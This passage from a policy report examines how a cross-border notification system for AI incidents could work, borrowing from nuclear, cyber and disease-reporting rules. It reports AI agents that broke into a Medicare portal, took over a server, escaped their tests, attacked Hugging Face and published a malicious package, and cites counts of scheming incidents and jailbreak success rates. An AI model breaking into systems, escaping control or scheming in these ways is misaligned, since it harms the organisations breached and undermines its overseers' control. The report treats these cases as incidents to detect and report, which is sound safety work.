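One strength of the convention is that it requires notification even if nobody has been hurt, whereas the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require it only after harm has occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may discover that its model's weights were stolen but never learn what the thief did with them. Under a rule like the nuclear one, the theft alone could trigger a warning.

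Under Article 3, countries "may notify" others of accidents outside this definition, but they don't have to. The article doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but weapons aren't on the list of facilities covered by the duty to notify, so notification of a weapons accident is voluntary. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all declared that they intended to report such accidents anyway.

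The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has no penalties for countries that fail to report an accident. If two countries disagree about what the convention requires and can't settle the dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out of these procedures. The IAEA, which people often suggest as a model for a UN body on AI, has no power under the convention to enter a site and check what a government has told it.

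### How the messages get through

Each party must name a point of contact available at all hours and tell the IAEA about any change. The agency maintains the list of contacts and runs its own contact office. The IAEA says it gives the emergency contact details only to member states and relevant organisations, to keep the channels free for emergencies. A similar list could have kept OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach from waiting in a public mailbox.

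Contact points exchange notifications through a secure website, which they can also use to request help. The site has more than 1,000 registered users from over 150 countries, according to the IAEA's *Emergency notification and reporting*. It uses a common data format, so a country can connect its own emergency system instead of copying out radiation readings by hand during a crisis. Contact points can also use telephone, fax or email.

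The IAEA also tests the system with exercises. The smallest exercises check whether contact points answer. An unannounced check would quickly reveal a mailbox that staff read only once a day. The largest exercises simulate a severe accident over a day or more. In June 2025, more than 70 countries took part in one based on an imagined accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) helps governments explain an event to the public. It runs from 0, for an event with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The country where the event happened chooses the rating. Only Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan have been rated 7.

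A rating can change too much to serve as a first warning. Japan rated Fukushima 4 on 12 March, 5 on 18 March and 7 on 12 April, so a neighbour that waited for the final rating would have waited a month. But the scale handles near misses well. A near accident at a power plant with no safety provisions remaining is rated 3 even if no radiation escapes. This resembles the test air accident investigators use for serious incidents.

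Countries share less urgent lessons through a separate system for operating experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why they need it. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading readings led the operators to reduce the flow of emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, who had received no clear warning about the earlier event, made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

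Full reports in the operating-experience system go only to participants, which makes it easier to be frank about mistakes. After Chernobyl, plant operators also founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to exchange reports and inspect one another's plants. Separating these reports from urgent alerts would suit AI, because most near misses aren't urgent, but other developers still need to learn from them.

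### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. Japan notified the IAEA on the day of the earthquake, so the notification rule worked and the government was willing to send a first message.

The later messages were less useful, partly because the plant's instruments had lost power and its operator didn't know what was happening inside the reactors. Other governments made their own assessments, some of them wrong. On 16 March the head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that a pool of spent fuel had run dry, when it still held water. The same day, the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 km from the plant, while Japan had evacuated people within 20 km.

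In April the operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea. South Korea complained that it had received no warning, and Japan later accepted that it had not informed its neighbours well enough. The convention may not have required a warning, since Japan expected no significant effect abroad.

Governments also criticised the IAEA for adding little to what Japan told it. In September 2011 the agency's members asked it to provide, in future emergencies, its own analysis of the likely consequences. An AI notification system would face the same problem whenever a developer doesn't yet understand what its agents are doing, as was the case with OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face.

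### The ruthenium cloud

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope found in spent nuclear fuel. A reactor accident would have released many other isotopes too, so experts suspected a plant that processes spent fuel or makes radioactive sources. The French radiation safety institute traced the source using the measurements and weather data, and reported in November that it was probably between the Volga and the Urals.

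Russia's weather service confirmed raised levels near the Mayak reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, but the state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that there had been an accident. The IAEA asked European countries for measurements and possible causes, and no country reported an event that could explain the cloud. In 2019, nearly 70 scientists led by Olivier Masson of the French institute published an analysis of more than 1,000 measurements that pointed to Mayak as the likely source. Russia still has not acknowledged a release.

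Detection worked well here, and the main failure was unwillingness to report the release. The rule also left a possible excuse for not reporting it. The levels measured in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so the country responsible could have argued that the release had no safety significance abroad. That argument is weakened because the duty also covers releases that might become significant, and officials could not have been sure on the first day where the wind would carry this one. But nobody could force Russia to respond to that objection, or inspect the plant without its consent.

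### Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a navy test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. The defence ministry said radiation was normal, but officials in nearby Severodvinsk reported a brief rise, then removed their statement. Rosatom later said the test had involved an isotope power source. In October a US diplomat told a UN committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

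If the American account is right, the missile contained a reactor, and the convention covers reactors wherever they are. Even so, Russia probably had no duty to notify anyone, because there is no good evidence that the release threatened another country. The 1986 declarations on weapons accidents might have covered the explosion, but they were only statements of intent.

Outsiders also had less evidence than in 2017. The network that monitors for nuclear tests detected the blast, but several of its radiation stations in Russia stopped sending data in the following days, and Russia said that sharing the data was voluntary. Norway measured a trace of radioactive iodine but could not link it to the explosion. At Nyonoksa, the rule, the willingness to report and the detection all fell short, though the gap in the rule for small releases may be deliberate, since few governments would have accepted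 a duty to report every accident at a secret weapons range.

### What independent detection changes

Sweden could measure the Chernobyl cloud on its own soil without Soviet permission. The chance of such detection affects whether a government benefits from hiding an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that admitting an accident causes a government 10 units of embarrassment and being caught hiding one causes 30. Staying silent then causes less embarrassment on average only if the chance of being caught is below one in three.

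The ruthenium case shows the limits of this argument. Detection was likely, but a flat denial kept the consequences of being caught fairly mild. Detection best deters governments from staying silent when it identifies the source clearly enough that other governments are willing to act on it.

The convention gives countries some help with detecting accidents abroad. A country with no nuclear activities can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system if it borders a country that has an active nuclear programme and hasn't joined the convention. A 1987 EU rule goes further. If a member detects dangerous radiation and takes widespread measures to protect its population, it must tell the European Commission and the countries that may be affected, even if the accident happened elsewhere.

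### Could anyone detect an AI incident from abroad?

Outsiders can detect some AI incidents, but far less reliably than nuclear accidents. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether investigators could use public information to find AI systems operating outside human control. They reviewed existing research, interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of observable trace. They think such monitoring is worth building now, but conclude that public sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

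Conversations that users publish are the easiest evidence to collect. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 of them and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, although some of the increase could reflect more people using AI agents and posting about them. This method can show a trend in how models behave, but it would miss an agent that has no user or whose user never posts anything.

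The specialists had most confidence in a different trace, the network traffic between an agent and the computers that run its model. Only a few cloud companies run the most capable models, so an agent that depends on one has to keep contacting them. But those companies hold the best data, which foreign governments usually can't see. An agent running on someone's own hardware wouldn't need to contact them. This kind of monitoring would probably also have missed the start of the Hugging Face attack, because a developer's agents are supposed to contact the developer's own models during a test.

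Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of spotting an AI system that copies itself or makes unexpected outside connections as low with public sources alone, but high with access that regulators could require. Gomez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. A reporting threshold doesn't work if nobody has the data to tell when an event has crossed it.

The source of an AI incident is also harder to identify than that of a nuclear accident. Isotopes indicate what kind of facility released them, but hostile traffic may not show who or what sent it, as Hugging Face found in July. Some detection methods may also stop working. One agent was detected because it worked on a public code site for 56 hours without a break, but a later one could be instructed to work only during office hours.

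When Bollinger and colleagues published their study in June 2026, they had no confirmed case to test their methods on. In that summer's incidents, outsiders could see parts of what Mythos 5 did, such as the malicious package it published, but the clearest traces of the Medicare breach were in the private records of OpenAI and the Australian government.

The study recommends an international monitoring network, independent of AI companies and any single government, that would work with AI security institutes to get access to private data. As a precedent, it cites the IAEA, which uses public information to supplement its nuclear inspections. Even the proposal's supporters accept that cloud companies are unlikely to share their records voluntarily, and that regulation is the only realistic way to get them in the long run.

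In the meantime, countries can monitor their own networks without anyone's consent, which they would need to do anyway to guard against ordinary attackers. Forsmark's alarm was meant to protect the plant's own workers, but it gave the first warning of Chernobyl outside the Soviet Union.

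## How are cyber incidents reported within and between countries?

Cyber responders are often among the first officials to deal with an AI incident, as they were after the Medicare breach. The 1986 convention requires countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents, but no worldwide treaty does the same for cyberattacks. EU members must warn each other of them. Elsewhere, warnings depend mostly on trust between technical teams.

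### Three messages in about a month

The EU's NIS2 directive covers organisations that run important services, such as energy, transport, health care and cloud computing. They must report incidents that have seriously disrupted their services, cost them money or harmed others, as well as incidents that could do so. Most AI rules, by contrast, require a report only after harm has occurred.

The directive, as published on EUR-Lex (2022), sets three stages for reporting an incident. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the organisation sends an early warning. In it, the organisation states, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it adds a first assessment of the severity and any available technical traces that could help others recognise the attack. A final report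 on the cause and remedies is due a month after that second message. If the incident is still going on then, the organisation sends a progress report instead and the final report later.

The first message is short so that reporting does not take people away from dealing with the incident, according to the *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*. The office that receives the warning should reply within 24 hours if possible, and give advice if asked.

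In the EU, the office that receives an incident report passes the warning to other member states. Suppose an attack on a cloud company with its main EU establishment in Ireland also disrupts hospitals in Italy. The company must report to the Irish authorities within a set number of hours, and they must then inform Italy and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, "without undue delay". Because the Irish authorities have no deadline in hours, Italy could hear late even if the company reported on time.

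### When the manufacturer has to report

Under NIS2, the organisation that suffers an incident must report it. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Organisations that support open-source software must report too, to the extent that they help develop it, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) says that companies previously disclosed flaws mainly under voluntary arrangements.

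The manufacturer files a single report on a platform run by ENISA. The European Commission's page *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the report goes to the national response team where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That team must then forward it without delay to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available. This is probably the closest legal precedent for an AI warning, because the maker of the faulty product starts the process and every member state where the product is sold receives the report.

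Even so, the Act might not cover a flaw exploited by a runaway agent. Under the Act, a flaw is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. In July OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw nobody knew about, but no person had told them to, so the software's maker could argue that no malicious actor was involved.

| | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act | CIRCIA (United States, not yet in force) |
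|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organisations that run important services | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Organisations in 16 critical sectors |
| First message | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment |
| Fuller message | 72 hours | 72 hours | Updates when new information appears |
| Final report | One month after the fuller message | 14 days after a remedy is available for an exploited flaw; one month for a severe incident | No fixed date |
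| Warning to other countries | Affected EU members | EU members where the product is available | No equivalent duty |

The US rule implements the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, after missing its September target. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) explains that the 2024 draft would require about 316,000 organisations to report, but that the final scope is unknown.

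### How response teams warn each other

Most countries have a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), and these teams often warn one another without involving diplomats. Many belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which began in 1990 after two computer worms showed how poorly teams coordinated. It now has more than 700 member teams, many from companies. Members know whom to call at other teams and have often met them.

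Teams from rival countries cooperate in some of these networks. APCERT, the network for Asia and the Pacific, includes teams from China, Taiwan, Japan and India and runs joint drills. UN members have also endorsed a norm that no country should attack another's response team or use its own team for attacks. But politics can still affect the networks. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

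The sender usually marks a warning with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know; "amber+strict" leaves out the clients |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community |
| Clear | Anyone |

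A second set of labels, the Permissible Actions Protocol, limits what recipients may do with the information. For example, a team might have to avoid connecting to the attacker's server, because that could reveal that defenders have found it. Neither protocol has legal force of its own. A team that ignores a label risks receiving fewer warnings in future. This gives teams a strong reason to follow the labels, but does little to deter a government from ordering a team to hand the information over.

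Software flaws are reported through a separate process called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the finding. Google's Project Zero normally gives makers 90 days. If the same flaw affects several companies, a national response team can contact them all and agree on a publication date.

OpenAI used this route when it wrote to Services Australia's mailbox for reporting security flaws. The route is meant for senders who have only found a flaw, but OpenAI's agent had already exploited one. Services Australia needed to be told sooner, and also needed to know what the agent had read and changed.

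### Hotlines and the UN directory

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three channels for communicating about cyber matters: a link between their response teams, a phone line between senior security officials, and the existing link between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had exchanged messages about arms since 1988. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the link between the centers to warn Russia about interference in the US election. Press reports described this as the first time either country had used it for a cyber matter.

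The channel delivered the message, but it is unclear whether the warning changed anything. Russian intelligence had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails, and Russia continued to deny involvement. American officials saw no major disruption of the voting a week later, but nobody can show that the warning was the reason.

In 2015, the United States and China agreed on a hotline for problems that arose when one side asked the other for help with cybercrime. Officials endorsed it again in 2016 and 2017. There seems to be no public account of its use in a crisis, so it offers little evidence about how well the AI channel the two countries announced in September 2026 would work.

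The UN opened a global directory of cyber contacts in May 2024, and more than 100 countries have joined. Each can name a diplomat and a technical office, and the UN checks regularly that the contacts respond. Joining is voluntary, and members don't have to send warnings or act on them. Little is publicly known about the directory's use in real incidents, although governments would probably keep successful exchanges confidential.

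### When a report arms an attacker

Anyone who receives a report about an unfixed flaw can learn from it how to break into every system that has the flaw. The best-known worry is about China, where, since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. This duty applies even to flaws that nobody has exploited, unlike the EU's, which covers only flaws that attackers are already using. The Chinese rule also forbids people to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

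The stated purpose of China's rule is to regulate how people find, report, fix and publish flaws, and to prevent security risks. That purpose is reasonable in itself. The rule also requires companies to fix their products promptly, and a ministry that learns of a flaw early can press the company to fix it and warn operators of vulnerable networks.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, used Chinese government websites and other public documents to trace where the reports went. It found that the ministry's system passed reported flaws to the national response team and to a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that also runs hacking operations. Some of the response team's partners had past links to military hacking.

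The study shows that attackers could probably get the reports, but does not trace any particular report to an attack. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might explain why Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, and other explanations are possible.

The rule puts pressure on companies. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in software around the world, to the foundation that maintains it, which was best placed to fix the flaw. The Chinese ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

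Western agencies have the same conflict of interest. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for years so that it could exploit the flaw. Other people obtained and published the agency's tool for doing so, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to infect computers in about 150 countries. Dozens of security experts made a similar point about the Cyber Resilience Act in 2023, warning that the reports it requires would give many government offices a running list of unfixed flaws.

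The EU partly addressed this concern by letting the first response team delay sharing in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions. A team can hold back all or part of a report because the information is too sensitive. According to Springlex's *Article 4 Terms and conditions for applying cybersecurity-related grounds* (2026), it can also withhold a report from a particular national team, or delay sharing if the reporting platform has suffered an incident. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) refers to both sets of sharing labels and gives the example of a manufacturer about to release a fix.

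Delaying a report protects people who can't yet install a fix, but it also keeps other countries from defending themselves. If they knew about the flaw, they might be able to switch off the product or watch for attacks even without a fix. A shorter message could give them much of what they need by naming the product and the signs of an attack without explaining how the attack works.

Companies have started to restrict information in this way. In 2025 Chinese state-backed groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software, and Microsoft investigated whether a leak from its own early-warning programme for security firms had helped them. Nobody has publicly proved a leak, but Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to participants in countries that make companies report flaws to the government, including China. It now sends those participants a written description instead.

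An AI incident report could be dangerous for the same reasons, especially if it contained the prompts that made a model carry out an attack or a transcript of a successful break-in.

### Duplicate reports, too many reports and missing ones

In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. CIRCIA will add another, though a company may be exempt if it has already reported to an agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

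Reporting duties also overlap in the EU. A hospital that loses patient data in an attack may have to report it under both NIS2 and the EU's data protection law, and the maker of the faulty software may have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) considers the Act's single filing a key advantage over the other two laws, but warns that a manufacturer that files with the wrong national team may have to file again. The European Commission has proposed a single mechanism for all these reports.

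Companies also worry about the volume of reports. Commenters told CISA that its draft definition would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. In 2024, CISA estimated that it would receive about 210,000 reports by 2033, or roughly 70 a day if reporting had started in 2026. In November 2026, the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, although it was hiring again, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026).

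Numerical thresholds can reduce the reporting load. Gomez and colleagues describe the EU's rules for financial firms, which use thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or effects in at least two member states. These thresholds are easy to apply to a failed payment system. The Medicare breach would probably have met none of them, since the agent read some files and the portal kept working. Thresholds based on disruption would filter out many of the AI incidents where a warning is most needed.

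Under-reporting is harder to measure, because agencies usually can't see the incidents that victims don't report. The FBI could do so for one ransomware group, Hive, after secretly gaining access to its network in July 2022. It saw whom Hive was attacking and found that only about 20% of the victims had contacted law enforcement. That gap is large, though the figure covers only one criminal group and reporting was mostly voluntary.

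Fear of legal trouble is probably one reason organisations fail to report incidents. Under NIS2, the mere act of reporting must not increase an organisation's liability. CIRCIA goes further and generally bars the use of reports as evidence in court. Neither law excuses the poor security that allowed the attack.

Evidence on whether such protection works is mixed. Since 2015, US law has protected companies that share signs of cyberattacks with the government. Despite this protection, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because an important contributor had stopped sharing.

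Removing the protection that keeps incident findings out of court would probably do harm. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on cyber incidents and found that lawyers often discourage written findings, because an opponent could demand them in court. Investigators may leave no clear record of what went wrong. The National Law Review advises AI companies to have lawyers direct their investigations, which could have the same effect.

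### Where the cyber model fits AI incidents

Reporting in stages would suit AI incidents well. If OpenAI had been required to send a short warning within 24 hours of finding the Medicare breach, Services Australia would have received it 29 days before the actual email, and OpenAI could have corrected the details later.

Using existing offices would also save time. Response teams already have duty staff, secure channels and contacts abroad, and many AI incidents involve break-ins that they know how to handle. Governments already tend to build on such offices. In a sample studied by Schwab and colleagues, four in five public bodies that deal with general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. The teams would need extra training, and their forms would need new questions about the model involved. CISA's updated form uses standard terms for attackers' techniques so that staff can spot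 related incidents. Similar terms for AI agents' behaviour would help.

Some cyber deadlines would need changing for AI incidents. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available. If nobody knows how to correct a model's behaviour, that deadline might never arrive.

The biggest difference between AI and cyber incidents is that the source of an AI incident may be a friendly company's system. Cyber responders usually assume the source is hostile and avoid revealing what they know. With a runaway agent, the victim should contact the developer as soon as possible, because the developer can stop the agent and knows what it did. But the victim may not know whether it is dealing with an attacker or a runaway agent, as in the Hugging Face case.

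The liability rules are also hard to apply to AI incidents. NIS2 and CIRCIA mainly protect organisations that report attacks on themselves. An AI developer would be reporting that its own system had broken into someone else's computers, and full immunity could leave the victim without compensation. A law could instead stop people from using the warning itself as evidence, but still let the victim prove its case from server logs and other records.

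## How could a cross-border notification system for AI incidents work?

A notification system has to send a short warning from whoever first learns of an AI incident to the people it endangers in other countries. Existing notification systems for aviation, nuclear and cyber incidents have workable rules for most of this. The rule for what triggers a warning is the hardest to borrow, because in the first hours of an AI incident nobody may know how much harm it did or whether a person was behind it.

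### Which events should count?

Most AI laws require a report only after harm is confirmed. This keeps the number of reports low, but it would have excluded nearly all the known incidents of 2026. The US agencies' definition of a control incident covers many of those incidents, but the sender must first establish that nobody instructed the agent. The nuclear convention avoids both problems because it requires notification when a release of radioactive material may cross a border, whatever caused it.

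An AI rule could work the same way. It would cover any event in which an AI system appears to have entered, changed or damaged something in another country without permission, or to have helped a person do so. The Medicare breach, the GTG-1002 campaign and a break-in by a hijacked agent would all count. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, considered intent as a criterion and rejected it. Responders can rarely determine intent in time, and the international rules on disease outbreaks work without it.

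Another option is to define incidents by what the developer has claimed about its model. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. In this safety case, the developer would argue that the model poses no unacceptable risk of harms such as a large cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model can't help an amateur attack critical infrastructure, and then discovered that a user was getting such help with an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the power supply wasn't disrupted.

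This trigger includes near misses, and staff can apply it quickly because the developer has done much of the thinking in advance. Ortega, who works at Apollo Research, acknowledges that it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. He suggests that the agency could review each document and insist on some broad claims. But broad claims can lead to a very large number of reports. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and users try 1,000 jailbreaks a day (an invented figure). If 8.5% of them succeed, the rate OpenAI measured for Astra, the developer would have to send the agency 85 reports a day. The number of reports depends heavily on how strong the evidence must be before an event weakens a claim, which Ortega doesn't specify.

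The proposal covers only models that the public can already use, so it would have missed the incidents that happened during tests. It is also domestic, so a foreign victim would depend on the agency to pass on the warning. The 24-hour deadline, which Ortega takes from American rules for dangerous industries, is easier to adopt. Nuclear plants must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and genetic engineering laboratories must report an escaped organism within 24 hours.

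### Eight questions for escalating an incident

A system also needs a rule for how serious an event must be to warrant an international response. Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed one so far. They narrowed 27 possible criteria to eight and arranged them as a series of questions with three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries mobilise together, "alert" means that they share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

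| Question | If yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Continue; otherwise discard |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Continue; the framework excludes no field |
| 3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, have a dangerous model's weights been stolen and not contained, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the system? | Escalate at once |
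| 4. Does the incident share a cause with another recent one? | Assess them together |
| 5. Is the harm severe or catastrophic (the top two of five levels)? | Escalate |
| 6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad? | Escalate |
| 7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate |
| 8. Would a near miss have been severe, and could it happen to other developers or countries? | Alert; otherwise discard |

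The third question is the framework's biggest improvement on existing law because it applies before harm is confirmed. The fourth question allows minor incidents to be counted together. The lookback period is about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for a similar kind of use, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. A single developer can reliably check only for a shared technical cause, because the other two checks require data from its competitors.

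For permanent harm, responders start from the worst estimate that the first evidence allows, and lower it as they learn more. The reasoning comes from environmental economics. If a mistake can't be undone, it is worth giving something up to keep the option of acting open until better information arrives.

Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, including GTG-1002, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. In one of the two alert cases, security researchers got into an exposed database in less than three minutes. It held about 1.5 million access tokens for Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. The researchers reported the exposed database before anyone did serious damage.

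The test also revealed some problems. Gomez and colleagues discarded a case about military targeting software under a military exclusion, although the published framework excludes no fields. That case may have been the most harmful of the ten. Psychological harm from chatbots never reached the severe level, because the scale was built around tangible losses. It escalated only because people use the chatbots in many countries, and on that basis it would stay escalated permanently. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest responding when harm rises above an agreed baseline. They chose and judged the ten cases themselves, and accept that other assessors might decide differently.

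Surprisingly, the Medicare breach would not be escalated on its own. AI caused it, but it meets none of the conditions for immediate escalation, the harm was minor and confined to Australia, and the agent was no longer active. The breach would lead to an alert if assessors thought it could easily have exposed patient records, and would otherwise be discarded. Grouping it with the attack on Hugging Face could change this. The agent entered the portal 23 days before that attack began, so the two events fall within the 30-day window. If they shared a technical cause, they would be escalated together because they did harm in two countries.

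This result makes sense because the framework is used to judge whether countries need to act together, but a victim needs to know about a break-in even if nobody else has to act. A notification system should therefore have a low threshold for warning the affected country and a higher one for warning all countries. The framework is much better suited to the higher threshold.

### The two-of-four rule for disease outbreaks

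The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, separate these decisions. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, require notification whenever they occur. For other events, a country asks four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

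If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making its assessment, even if it doesn't know what caused the outbreak. The WHO's director-general decides separately, with expert advice, whether to declare an international emergency. The WHO declared only eight between 2009 and 2024. A country can therefore send a warning without claiming that the event is a global emergency.

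The rule is deliberately sensitive. If officials know so little that each of the four answers is as likely to be yes as no, the chance of at least two yeses is 11 in 16, or 69%. If the rule required all four, the chance would be 1 in 16. In practice, the answers are related, so these figures only illustrate the difference.

An AI version could keep the first two questions and adapt the others. The third would ask whether the system may have reached, or may soon reach, people or computers in another country. The fourth would ask whether another government might misread the event and react harmfully, for example by blaming a rival state. It also seems necessary to require at least one yes on the third or fourth question. An agent that unexpectedly disables a hospital's booking system in its developer's own country would get a yes on each of the first two questions, but foreign governments may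 have no use for the warning.

| Event, as the developer knew it at the time | Serious? | Unusual? | Reach abroad? | Risk of misreading? | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, mid-September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents take over a server inside OpenAI, 5 July 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No | Not yet |
| Medicare breach, 11 August 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
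| Claude files visa forms on a US government site | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The second row is the difficult one. If responders counted every "unclear" as a yes, OpenAI would have sent a warning three days before its agents escaped. That warning would have been useful, but the same policy would produce many warnings about events that came to nothing. As a compromise, the health regulations let a country that is unsure consult the WHO confidentially without sending a formal notification. A developer could consult its own government's point of contact in the same way.

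The first warning probably shouldn't carry a severity rating. Ratings take time to assign, and Fukushima's changed twice in a month. Gomez and colleagues describe how the UN's humanitarian agencies replaced their three emergency levels in 2018 with a single decision on whether to scale up their response. An AI warning could instead state whether the agent is still active.

### Who should warn whom, and how fast?

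In aviation and nuclear safety, governments warn other governments. This keeps diplomats informed, but under this model an AI developer would have to explain the incident to its own government and then wait for officials to act. The cyber model of direct contact is faster. A developer could write to the affected country's point of contact and copy in its own country's, so that neither had to wait for the other. If it didn't yet know which country was affected, it would write to its own country's point of contact, which could alert the whole network.

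Developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least reason to share it, which Gomez and colleagues call "detection asymmetry". Developers' home governments would therefore need to require them by law to report incidents. People outside these companies should also be able to start the notification process. Gomez and colleagues' test cases include Russian influence campaigns that intelligence services, journalists and media auditors detected, but that produced no signal in any developer's own systems.

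A victim should also be able to send an enquiry. The health regulations allow the WHO to act on unofficial reports by asking the country concerned to verify them, and the country must give an initial reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan that it had learned about online. China replied late, on 3 January, but the enquiry gave the WHO a way to press for an answer. A victim might suspect an AI agent if the intruder does far more than its apparent task needs, or uses the skill of a state-backed group to get something trivial. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered both among the most useful signs.

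The air and nuclear rules require prompt notification but set no deadline in hours. This avoids forcing anyone to guess, but it also lets a company treat a month of checking as reasonable. A deadline of 24 hours from the first reasonable suspicion would leave less room for delay. If the agent is still active, the developer should telephone at once. Some warnings sent this early will be wrong, so senders need to be able to withdraw them easily and without embarrassment.

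Countries should also warn each other privately before making any public accusation. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends using a technical channel agreed in advance as soon as a foreign connection seems plausible, so that the two sides could exchange limited evidence and clarify their intentions.

### What should the messages say?

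The first message should fit on one page and contain only what the sender knows:

- sender, time, and a telephone number that somebody answers at all hours
- reference number, and whether this is an exercise
- what seems to have happened, in two sentences
- country, organisation and system affected
- when it began, and whether it is still going on
- developer, model and exact version, if known
- what the sender has stopped, and what the recipient should do now, such as saving logs from certain dates
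- how sure the sender is: confirmed, probable or possible
- who else has received the message, and who may see it

The exact model version is important in a notification because it lets another country check whether it is running the same model. Gomez and colleagues compare today's AI incident records to a report that a medicine caused harm but that omits the batch number a regulator needs.

Seventy-two hours after the first message, the sender would follow up with an update:

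- corrections to the first message
- a timeline in one agreed time zone
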